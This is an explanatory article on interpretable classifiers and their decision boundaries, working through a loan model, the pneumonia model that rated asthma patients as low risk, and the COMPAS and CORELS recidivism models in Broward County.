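# Interpretable decision boundaries in credit, insurance and recidivism models, and why they matter for trust

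## What a decision boundary is and what it means to understand one

A classifier is a model that uses facts about a case to assign it to a class, such as "will default" or "will repay". Lenders use classifiers to decide on loans, insurers use them to decide on cover and price, and some American courts use them to help decide whom to release or detain. Most classifiers compute a score from the facts, then compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. A bank, for example, lends if the score is on one side of the threshold and refuses if it is on the other. The decision boundary is the set of all possible cases whose score equals the threshold, where a small change in the facts can flip the decision. If x stands for the facts about a case, f(x) for its score and t for the threshold, the boundary is {x : f(x) = t}.

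Some decision boundaries are simple enough to write on an index card, while others have so many corners that even the people who built the model can't describe them. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a lender or a court gives up by choosing a boundary that people can follow, and about whether following it leads people to trust the model when they should. Much of this disagreement depends on what "following" a boundary means, which is easiest to see in a small example.

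### A loan model with two inputs

Take a fictional lender that predicts default from two facts: the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (the percentage of income that goes on debt payments) and the number of missed payments on the applicant's record. The lender uses logistic regression. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe this method as a linear model for the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Here the log-odds are

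z = −3 + 0.05 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

and the probability follows from p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default exceeds 20%. At 20% the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.39, so the lender refuses whenever z is above −1.39.

Setting z equal to −1.39 and solving gives the boundary. It lies at a ratio of about 32% with no missed payments, about 16% with one, and below 1% with two, so practically everyone with two missed payments is refused. Each missed payment lowers the boundary by 16 percentage points, because 0.8/0.05 = 16. On a graph with the ratio along one axis and missed payments along the other, the boundary is a single slanting line.

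Suppose an applicant has a ratio of 34% and one missed payment. Then z = −3 + 1.7 + 0.8 = −0.5, which means a 38% risk of default, and the lender refuses the loan.

The lender chooses the 20% threshold. Bandeira and colleagues call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter", and the right value depends on the cost of each kind of error. A threshold of 20% suits a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A lender with a threshold of 50% would have a parallel boundary much further out, at a ratio of 60% with no missed payments and 44% with one. The same applicant, still at 38% risk, would then get the loan. Writing the rule in log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't change who is refused.

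### How the shape depends on the type of model

A linear model's boundary is flat. It is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, with more. The boundary is easy to follow because the trade-off between inputs is the same everywhere. One missed payment counts as much as 16 points of debt ratio, whether the applicant has little debt or a lot. For the same reason, the model cannot represent a threshold above which debt suddenly matters more.

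A curved decision boundary can still be easy to understand if it has few inputs. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) uses real loan data to fit a rule that sets a minimum FICO score (a widely used American credit score) for each loan size. The rule can be drawn as a single curve. It classified 72.2% of new cases correctly, which was competitive with neural networks on the same data.

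A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests until each reaches an end point, or leaf. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) explain in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* that a tree with L leaves divides the space of possible cases into L regions, and that each region is a box if every test concerns one input. The score is constant inside a box and jumps at its walls, so the boundary is made up of the walls between accepted and refused boxes. No case needs to score exactly t, because the score can jump past t at the boundary. A tree with five leaves reproduces the fictional loan model almost exactly. It splits applicants by whether they have no missed payments, one, or more, then refuses the last group outright and cuts the other two at ratios of 32% and 16%. This works because missed payments come in whole numbers. If both inputs varied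 continuously, the tree would need a staircase with many steps to approximate the slanting line well.

An additive model sums the contributions of its inputs, as a linear model does, but lets each contribution follow a curve. In the notation of *BAM* (2026), the score is β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where β₀ is a constant and each f is the curve for one input. The loan model is the special case in which both curves are straight. If the lender's data showed that ratios under 20% carry no extra risk, the first curve would run flat up to 20% and then climb, and the boundary would bend accordingly. A clerk could still read one height off each chart, add them up and compare the total with the threshold. With twenty inputs, this would be tedious but possible. *BAM* notes that free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own, since nothing stops them from wiggling. Designers may also add terms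 for pairs of inputs to gain accuracy, which makes the model harder to read. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that a heatmap can display such a term, but that the contribution of a single input may then change, so its curve no longer shows its full effect on the score.

Boosted trees are much harder to understand. They sum hundreds or thousands of small trees, each correcting the ones before it. Every case lands in one box of every tree, and its score depends on the whole combination. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) works through an ensemble of just three trees, with three, four and two paths, which allows 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. In general, T trees with L leaves each allow up to L^T. Many of these combinations are impossible because the boxes do not overlap, but a large number can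 remain. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the regions that do exist in random forests, a related kind of tree ensemble, on several small datasets, and found more than a million with only a handful of trees.

This fragmentation helps the model follow the true division between classes. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) shows three crude trees whose average traces that division far better than any one of them. According to *The Geometry of Machine Learning Models* (2025), early trees may lay down broad regions and later ones may add fine cells that correct local errors. People cannot read those fine cells. A model with many trees can still be readable if each tree uses only one input. The explainable boosting machine, the additive model in the car-insurance study, also consists of boosted trees, but each main-effect tree uses a single input, so all the trees for that input add up to one curve.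 Models become hard to read when their trees mix several inputs. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) proves that one tree can exactly reproduce a whole ensemble, with a depth no greater than the depths of the original trees added together. This doesn't help much, because for a hundred trees of depth three, that guarantee allows a path of 300 tests.

Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of simple units. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units has a piecewise linear score, so its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, found a way to count the pieces. In one demonstration, they trained networks to separate two classes of points in a square, with 300 training points in each class. Ordinary training produced a boundary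 of 491 pieces and 99.65% accuracy on test points. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from points altered slightly to cause errors, produced 254 pieces and 100% accuracy, so the extra pieces did not improve accuracy in that case. Even the simpler boundary takes 254 line segments to describe, and people can follow it only because a boundary with two inputs can be drawn, which is not possible with twenty.

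### Three things a person may want to know

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish between explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, and examining how the output would change if the input did, which they call counterfactual inspection. A shallow decision tree serves all three needs because a person can look at the entire tree, follow the path of one case, or trace a different path. Other models can meet one of these needs without meeting the others, as the case of the refused applicant shows.

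*How to Explain Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that a complete interpretation of a classifier, meaning one that agrees with the model on every possible input, is equivalent to the decision boundary. The result is sound, but a person may not be able to understand a complete description. For example, the paper's candidates for readable models include piecewise linear networks, which can have an enormous number of pieces.

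Someone who wants to know why this applicant failed needs to know how much each part of the sum contributed. Even with a formula this simple, the answer depends on the point of comparison. The ratio added 1.7 to the log-odds and the missed payment added 0.8, which makes debt look like the main reason, but those figures compare the applicant with an imaginary one who has no debt. If the comparison is instead with someone who has a ratio of 30% and a clean record, the ratio adds only 0.2, while the missed payment still adds 0.8.

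Which changes would move the applicant across the boundary is a separate question. Cutting the ratio from 34% to 16% would be enough. Erasing the missed payment would not, because an applicant with a ratio of 34% and a clean record still has a predicted risk of 21%. Erasing it and cutting the ratio to 32% would be enough. A statement of what would have had to be different is called a counterfactual explanation. It offers recourse only if the person can actually make the change, which is true of paying down debt but not of erasing a missed payment.

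*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that such a statement reveals little of the model, because it describes how the decision depended on outside facts without explaining the internal logic. An applicant who learns the figure of 16% does not learn where the boundary lies for people with clean records. True reasons can reveal just as little. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, give the example of a lender that refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. If it tells a young applicant that people aged 20 or under with that income do not get loans, the statement is faithful to the model but conceals that age did not affect the decision.

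### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two ways to give people any of this knowledge. One is to use an interpretable model, whose form lets a person work out which side of the boundary a case falls on and why. The other is to keep a black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's decision that a separate method produces after training.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. By that definition, the two-input loan model is a black box to the applicant if the lender hides the formula, even though a clerk at the bank could calculate the result with a pocket calculator.

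Post-hoc methods often rely on a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. LIME, which Liao and Varshney describe, makes slightly altered copies of one case, runs the black box on them, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as a feature attribution, which splits the prediction into a contribution from each input.

Rudin argues that such an account must be wrong somewhere, because an account that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten. If the surrogate's score is close to the original's, the two will disagree about the decision mainly near the threshold, where a refused applicant has most to gain from an accurate answer. Rudin urges the use of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She accepts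 that some field might need a complete black box but says she has never encountered such a field. The Broward County case tests that position. Liao and Varshney concede that approximations leave out corner cases, but argue that an approximate rule may be enough for someone who only wants to predict roughly what a model will do, while someone looking for a fault needs more.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers used the word "interpretable" without agreeing on its meaning, and split model transparency into three parts. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether there is a proof that it will settle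 on a unique solution. The fictional loan model does well on all three, but a large model of the same type might not. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because with enough inputs or depth they can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still use these terms. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

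Readable weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity. The weight of 0.8 for a missed payment correctly describes the model, but it too could change if the lender added a third input.

Lipton and Rudin disagree about how to classify post-hoc explanations. Lipton treats them as one kind of interpretability, useful because they don't affect predictive performance and risky because someone can tune them to sound plausible. Rudin would stop calling them explanations. Rudin deliberately defines an interpretable model loosely, as one whose designers constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the field, and holds that no single definition will fit every field.

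### Accuracy and AUC

Comparing readable and unreadable models requires a measure of how well each one predicts. One such measure is accuracy, the number of correct refusals and correct acceptances divided by the total number of cases. Accuracy depends on the threshold, and it can be high even for a useless model. For example, if one borrower in ten defaults, a model that accepts everyone is 90% accurate.

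AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on any one threshold. Bandeira and colleagues explain it as the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (here, a defaulter) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. If four people borrow, with predicted risks of 38%, 21%, 15% and 10%, and the ones at 38% and 15% default, the defaulter has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 0.75. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% would increase the number of borrowers the lender judged correctly from two to three, but the AUC would still be 0.75.

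AUC depends only on the ranking, so it misses other faults. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the AUC would not change, but the refused applicant's 38% would become 19% and the lender would approve the loan. For this reason, *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), a study that builds credit scorecards, reports AUC alongside separate measures of whether the probabilities are right and whether decisions based on them are beneficial. Bandeira and colleagues add that the curve used to calculate AUC can be misleading when one class is rare, as defaulters and fraudsters usually are.

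### Warranted trust, and whose trust it is

A high score on these measures may not settle whether to trust a model, because a person who hands over a decision may care about which cases the model gets right as well as how many. Lipton accepts that if trust is only confidence that a model performs well, then an accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to make the model better or worse and see whether people's trust changes accordingly. Trust that comes from an attractive interface fails this test because it would remain if the model broke. Experimenters usually observe behaviour, so in practice they measure warranted trust by whether people rely on a model when it is reliable and not when it is unreliable. Other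 researchers call this behaviour appropriate reliance, and it can occur without warranted trust. For example, someone who trusts a good model only because they like its interface relies on it appropriately by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure warranted trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, reduces the measurement to how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. If a model is correct on 90 of 100 loan applications, a loan officer who follows every recommendation accepts all 90 correct outputs and catches none of the 10 errors. The officer's complete agreement with the model doesn't show any ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

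Understanding the boundary helps this officer only if it helps to tell good outputs from bad ones, which it sometimes does. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is no better than a coin toss overall, and an explanation showing that it does better on certain groups. A user can then rely on it for those groups. A readable model also lets users see what it leaves out, as Rudin points out. If the bank caused the refused applicant's missed payment, the officer can remove it from the calculation, see the risk drop from 38% to 21%, and treat the application as borderline. But if the probabilities are right, 62 of every 100 applicants like this one would have repaid, and the officer cannot identify them by studying the formula.

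The officer is one of several people whose trust is at issue. Applicants risk being denied loans they deserve, often with no choice about whether the lender uses a model. They mostly need a true reason and some recourse, and the law in several places grants a right to an explanation. The model's owner has to decide whether to use it, and answers for its errors and its legality. Regulators have to judge how it treats everyone. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, treats explainability as essential for accountability, compliance and consumers' trust. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper adds that supervisors are unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand.

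These interests can conflict. Zhong and colleagues point out that each faithful explanation reveals part of the boundary, and that a competitor with enough explanations can rebuild the model. A lender may therefore want a boundary that its own staff can read but outsiders cannot reconstruct, while a regulator looking for discrimination has reason to ask for the whole boundary.

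## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but that the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

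The reason came from another model in the project, which consisted of if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

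The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma error too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it to zero or to a positive number. On one of the project's datasets, however, logistic regression predicted less well, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86 for the neural networks.

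### Five models on the same patients

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died. The records come from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, according to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025). The dataset has 46 inputs for each patient, including age, medical history, blood tests and X-ray findings. In the 2015 study, Caruana's team trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

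| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The additive models scored slightly higher. The comparison doesn't include the neural networks, but in the 1990s they beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. Using a readable model therefore doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy here, and the benchmark on 216 datasets tests whether that is usual.

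The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Lengerich and colleagues estimate that a history of asthma lowers the odds of death in these data by 20% when the other inputs are held equal, and they get this result with every type of model they use.

### How the additive model works

The model with pairs has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The link function g converts that probability to log-odds. β₀ and the curves fᵢ are the same as in the simpler additive model, and each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap for a pair of inputs. The pneumonia model has 56 of these curves and heatmaps, with one curve for each of its 46 inputs and 10 heatmaps for pairs chosen from the 1,035 possible.

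A baseline risk of death of about 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Being under 50 lowers the log-odds by 0.27, and being 86 raises them by 0.35. If the other terms cancel out, an 86-year-old has log-odds of −1.85, or a predicted risk of 13.6%. Asthma cuts the odds by 20%, which subtracts 0.22 from the log-odds, so an otherwise identical patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 11.2%. A hospital that admitted everyone above 12% would admit the patient without asthma and send the one with asthma home.

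The error moves the boundary for every asthma patient. The age curve rises by 0.20 between 70 and 82, so asthma lowers an 82-year-old's score slightly more than being 70 would.

The usual software for learning such curves is the Explainable Boosting Machine, a fast version of the 2015 method. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it in *InterpretML*. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes its training step by step. Training starts with a constant, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data, so every patient gets the same prediction. The algorithm then takes one input, such as age, and fits a small tree to the remaining errors. By default, the tree has at most three leaves, so it can sort patients into at most three age groups. The algorithm multiplies the tree's output by a learning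 rate of 0.01, adds the result to the score, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. Each round goes through all the inputs. Training stops after 5,000 rounds, or earlier if predictions on a separate set of cases haven't improved for 50 rounds.

The trees for age add up to a stepped curve, which works as a lookup table with one value for each range of ages. Because the learning rate is low, the order of the inputs makes little difference. After finishing the curves for single inputs, the algorithm tries a small tree on every pair of inputs, keeps the pairs that best reduce the remaining errors, and trains them in the same rotation. Finally, it shifts each term so that its average over the training data is zero, and adds the difference to β₀. A person can then remove any one term without biasing the predictions overall.

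This procedure makes the asthma error almost inevitable. When the rotation first reaches asthma, asthma patients have died less often than the current score predicts, so the tree lowers their score slightly. Later rounds lower it further until the predicted and actual death rates match. The algorithm can't distinguish a mild illness from a well-treated one, because the inputs don't include the treatment.

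### Why the test score hid the error

The 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care and tended to survive. A low score was therefore correct for them and raised the model's AUC. A model that gave the true risk of an untreated asthma patient would have done worse on this test. The test measured how well each model predicted death under the care those hospitals provided, but the decision to send someone home depends on what would happen without that care. A larger test set from the same hospitals would have had the same problem.

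Anyone who knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia can see the error in a plotted curve. A doctor who has seen it can disregard the model for asthma patients and still use it for others, and warranted trust requires this kind of selective reliance. Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious terms that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably again because such patients got earlier or more aggressive care. Lengerich and colleagues put the reductions in the odds of death at 18% and more than 30%. These findings justified the original researchers' worry about undiscovered errors, at least for models trained on these data.

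Other odd curves have different causes. The predicted risk drops above the age of 100, where there are few patients and the error bars are wide. Caruana and colleagues found that the curve for heart rate is flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. The records listed a heart rate of zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

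Lengerich and colleagues automated part of this search. One of their tests detects sudden jumps by replacing a short stretch of the curve with a straight line and checking whether the predictions get worse. The other detects peaks, where risk rises and then falls. It ignores valleys because they usually mark a healthy range. They applied the method to three intensive care datasets collected over about three decades at a single hospital system. In the newest dataset, the risk of death is highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and falls at severe levels. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rises sharply at 3 and 6 mg/dL, which suggests that treatment explains the fall. The treatment records make this explanation more convincing than the curve alone could, but Lengerich and colleagues say that only prospective studies could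 establish the cause. Neither test is much use for the asthma error, because a yes-or-no input has no slope to change direction.

### Repairing a curve

Someone editing the model can delete a term, flatten part of a curve, replace a jump with a straight line, or force part of a curve to rise or fall steadily. In satellite-image analysis, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes such editing as choosing which regions of the input space should produce a detection, which means the editor redraws the decision boundary directly.

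Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editing tool called GAM Changer and worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, which gave asthma patients an average risk. They called this edit conservative, since the right figure may well be higher. The data include too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to determine it. The team also raised the risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. Among 5,000 sample patients, this edit affected 28 and caused two new errors, a drop in accuracy of 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

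Correcting a model can reduce its performance by much more than that. Hsiao and colleagues trained an Explainable Boosting Machine to predict where the ground had spread sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using five inputs at 7,291 sites. The model predicted lower risk where groundwater was very shallow, although wet ground is more likely to liquefy and move. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres down, and the ground had spread at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues redrew the curves for groundwater, strength of shaking and distance to the river, along with the related pair terms. AUC on the test sites fell from 0.88 to 0.80, and accuracy from 80% to 75%.

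Since the test sites came from the same earthquake, this fall doesn't prove that the repair was a mistake. But there is no evidence that the repaired model predicts better anywhere else. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, kept the ground stable at the shallow sites. If so, the original curves were useful in Christchurch for reasons that might not hold in another city, and choosing between the two models would require data from another earthquake. The pneumonia researchers were in a stronger position because they knew why asthma patients had survived.

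### When readable curves mislead

A curve can also look right when the model is wrong. Suppose that asthma and wheezing, two inputs to the pneumonia model, always occurred together and jointly lowered the risk score by 0.22. The model could assign the whole effect to either one, or it could assign +0.50 to asthma and −0.72 to wheezing. All three versions make identical predictions, but the last would reassure a doctor because its asthma term raises the score, even though patients with asthma would still be rated as low risk and sent home.

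Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general form of the problem. If some function h₁ of one input nearly equals a function h₂ of another, then

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δh₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δh₂(x₂)]

for any number Δ, so the data can't determine which pair of curves is right. Statisticians call this concurvity. Centring each curve at zero doesn't remove it. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two models that differed in one of their three inputs had nearly the same prediction error, 0.528 and 0.539, although only one used the inputs that directly affected the outcome. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes a training penalty that makes the curves less correlated, but Zhang and colleagues found that curves trained this way could still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. They recommend showing experts several models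 that predict about equally well.

The Explainable Boosting Machine reduces the problem by cycling through the inputs, so that correlated inputs tend to share an effect. However, an error of −0.22 may then appear as two terms of −0.11, which are easier to overlook. Effects can also move between a single input's curve and a pair term. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a step called purification, which prevents this by assigning everything an input explains alone to that input's curve.

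Because inputs are correlated, deleting one and retraining the model is also riskier than setting its learned curve to zero. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves change when inputs are added or removed. If the modellers had dropped asthma from the data, the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease could have absorbed part of its effect.

The number of curves is another difficulty. A specialist can read 56 terms, but Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000. They suggest sorting the terms by importance or looking only at those that matter for one patient, often fewer than 100. The second approach explains individual predictions well, but it won't reveal an error that affects only patients nobody has looked at.

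Reviewing even a few curves takes effort and expertise, and deciding whether to believe a curve can be harder than reading it correctly. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked twelve hospital doctors to review eight of the 68 terms in an intensive-care model. The researchers had chosen four terms that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the terms correctly, where guessing would give about 50%, and typically felt certain that they understood the terms. But they disagreed about which terms contradicted medical knowledge and should be left out.

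Wang and colleagues saw similar disagreement when seven data scientists tried their tool on a loan model. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another of the five wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer records every edit and lets users reverse it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards can't stop someone from deliberately introducing a bias.

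## Predicting reoffending in Broward County: COMPAS and a three-rule model

Officials in several American states use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the 1990s, to rate how likely defendants and prisoners are to reoffend. Its owner, equivant, formerly called Northpointe, does not publish the formula, so the people it rates cannot inspect it the way the pneumonia researchers inspected their model to find and repair an error.

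*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the main version of COMPAS. After an arrest, officials ask the defendant 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. One model predicts reoffending in general and another predicts violent reoffending. Each produces a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Defendants can learn the thresholds and their own scores, but not which answers raised their scores above a threshold.

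In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where open-records laws had made the scores available. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) counts 11,757 people in these data who were scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica's main finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Anyone can also use the data to test another model on the same people and compare it with COMPAS, as much of the research on readable models in criminal justice has done.

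### Loomis and Rodriguez

In the same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*. A judge who mentioned Eric Loomis's COMPAS score had sentenced him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that using a secret formula violated his right to due process. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers on his own form and that the judge had other grounds for the decision. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required a written warning that the formula is a trade secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

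In 2016, a parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly spotless record of rehabilitation, after he received a high COMPAS score. Rodriguez could check the answers on his form, and Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who wrote about the case in the *New York Times* in 2017, reported that he found a wrong one. He could not show that it mattered, because he did not know how much weight the formula gave to that question. He left prison only in 2017, after another hearing.

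Mistakes of this kind may be common. If officials enter 1% of answers wrongly and the score draws on more than 130 of them, as Rudin assumes, most forms contain an error (73% of them for exactly 130 independent answers). But equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 statement about a critical study, that the risk score has only six inputs and that the vast majority of the 137 items measure a person's needs, such as treatment. With six inputs and the same error rate, about 6% of forms would have a mistake that could affect the score, though a prisoner who finds a wrong answer still can't tell whether it was one of those inputs.

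### Secrecy and complexity

COMPAS is a black box in Rudin's sense because it is secret rather than complicated. Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if equivant released it. The company's figure of six inputs also suggests that the model is not complicated.

Publishing a model removes secrecy but not complexity. It would probably be enough to make the COMPAS boundary readable, but not the boundary of a model made of a thousand boosted trees, because nobody could follow them. Even when a model is too complex to understand as a whole, publication would let people check their own cases. Rodriguez could have run his form twice, once with the wrong answer and once with the right one, and compared the scores.

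Because the COMPAS formula is secret, outsiders also have to infer which inputs it uses. According to Rudin, ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate model to the COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and COMPAS scores do not vary linearly with age, so a linear surrogate could give race a weight that it doesn't have in the original. Anyone with the formula could check whether race is an input. The formula would not show how often the model wrongly rates black and white defendants as dangerous, which ProPublica measured from the scores and later arrests.

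### Three rules with a proof attached

Someone who buys a secret tool presumably believes that an open one would predict less well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested that belief on the Broward data with an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). It produced this model, which Rudin later made the centrepiece of her argument:

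1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is the default, so the model has three rules. Rudin reports that its rates of correct and incorrect predictions in Broward County are similar to those of COMPAS.

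Anyone can trace this boundary. The model predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with a clean record, but not once he turns 21. For a 23-year-old with two prior offences, the prediction changes at 24. For someone with four prior offences, the model predicts arrest at any age, because the third rule has no age limit and the number of prior offences never falls.

CORELS selected this list from an enormous number of alternatives, though the list looks simple enough for a police officer to have jotted down. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about nine billion ways to choose five and put them in order. Older, greedy algorithms avoid this search by adding whichever condition helps most at each step and never revising earlier choices. If the resulting list is poor, nobody can tell whether the greedy search missed a better one or few good short lists exist.

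CORELS instead looks for the list d that minimises

R(d) = (share of training cases that d gets wrong) + λK

where K is the number of rules and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

The search method, branch and bound, builds lists one rule at a time and discards whole groups of lists that share the same opening rules. This works because the first rule that fits a person decides the case, so later rules cannot correct the opening rules' mistakes. The errors from the opening rules, plus the penalty for those rules, are therefore a lower bound on R for every list that begins with them.

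Suppose there are 1,000 people in the data and the best list so far has three rules and 330 errors, so R = 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. The algorithm then considers an opening of two rules that already misclassifies 345 people. Its lower bound is 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365, which is worse than 0.36, so the algorithm can drop every list that starts this way unchecked. If the opening had made 335 errors, its bound would be 0.355, which is below 0.36. But a third rule would raise the total to at least 0.365, so the algorithm would need to check only the two-rule list itself.

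Angelino and colleagues prove several further bounds. The algorithm can discard a rule that applies to fewer than 10 of the 1,000 people, because even if the rule were always right, it could not prevent enough errors to offset its penalty. Two openings with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so the algorithm keeps only the more accurate order. If two people have identical records but only one was arrested, every possible list misclassifies one of them, which raises the lower bound. The search ends when no candidates remain, and the best list found is then provably optimal. Rudin says the search took less than a minute on the Broward data.

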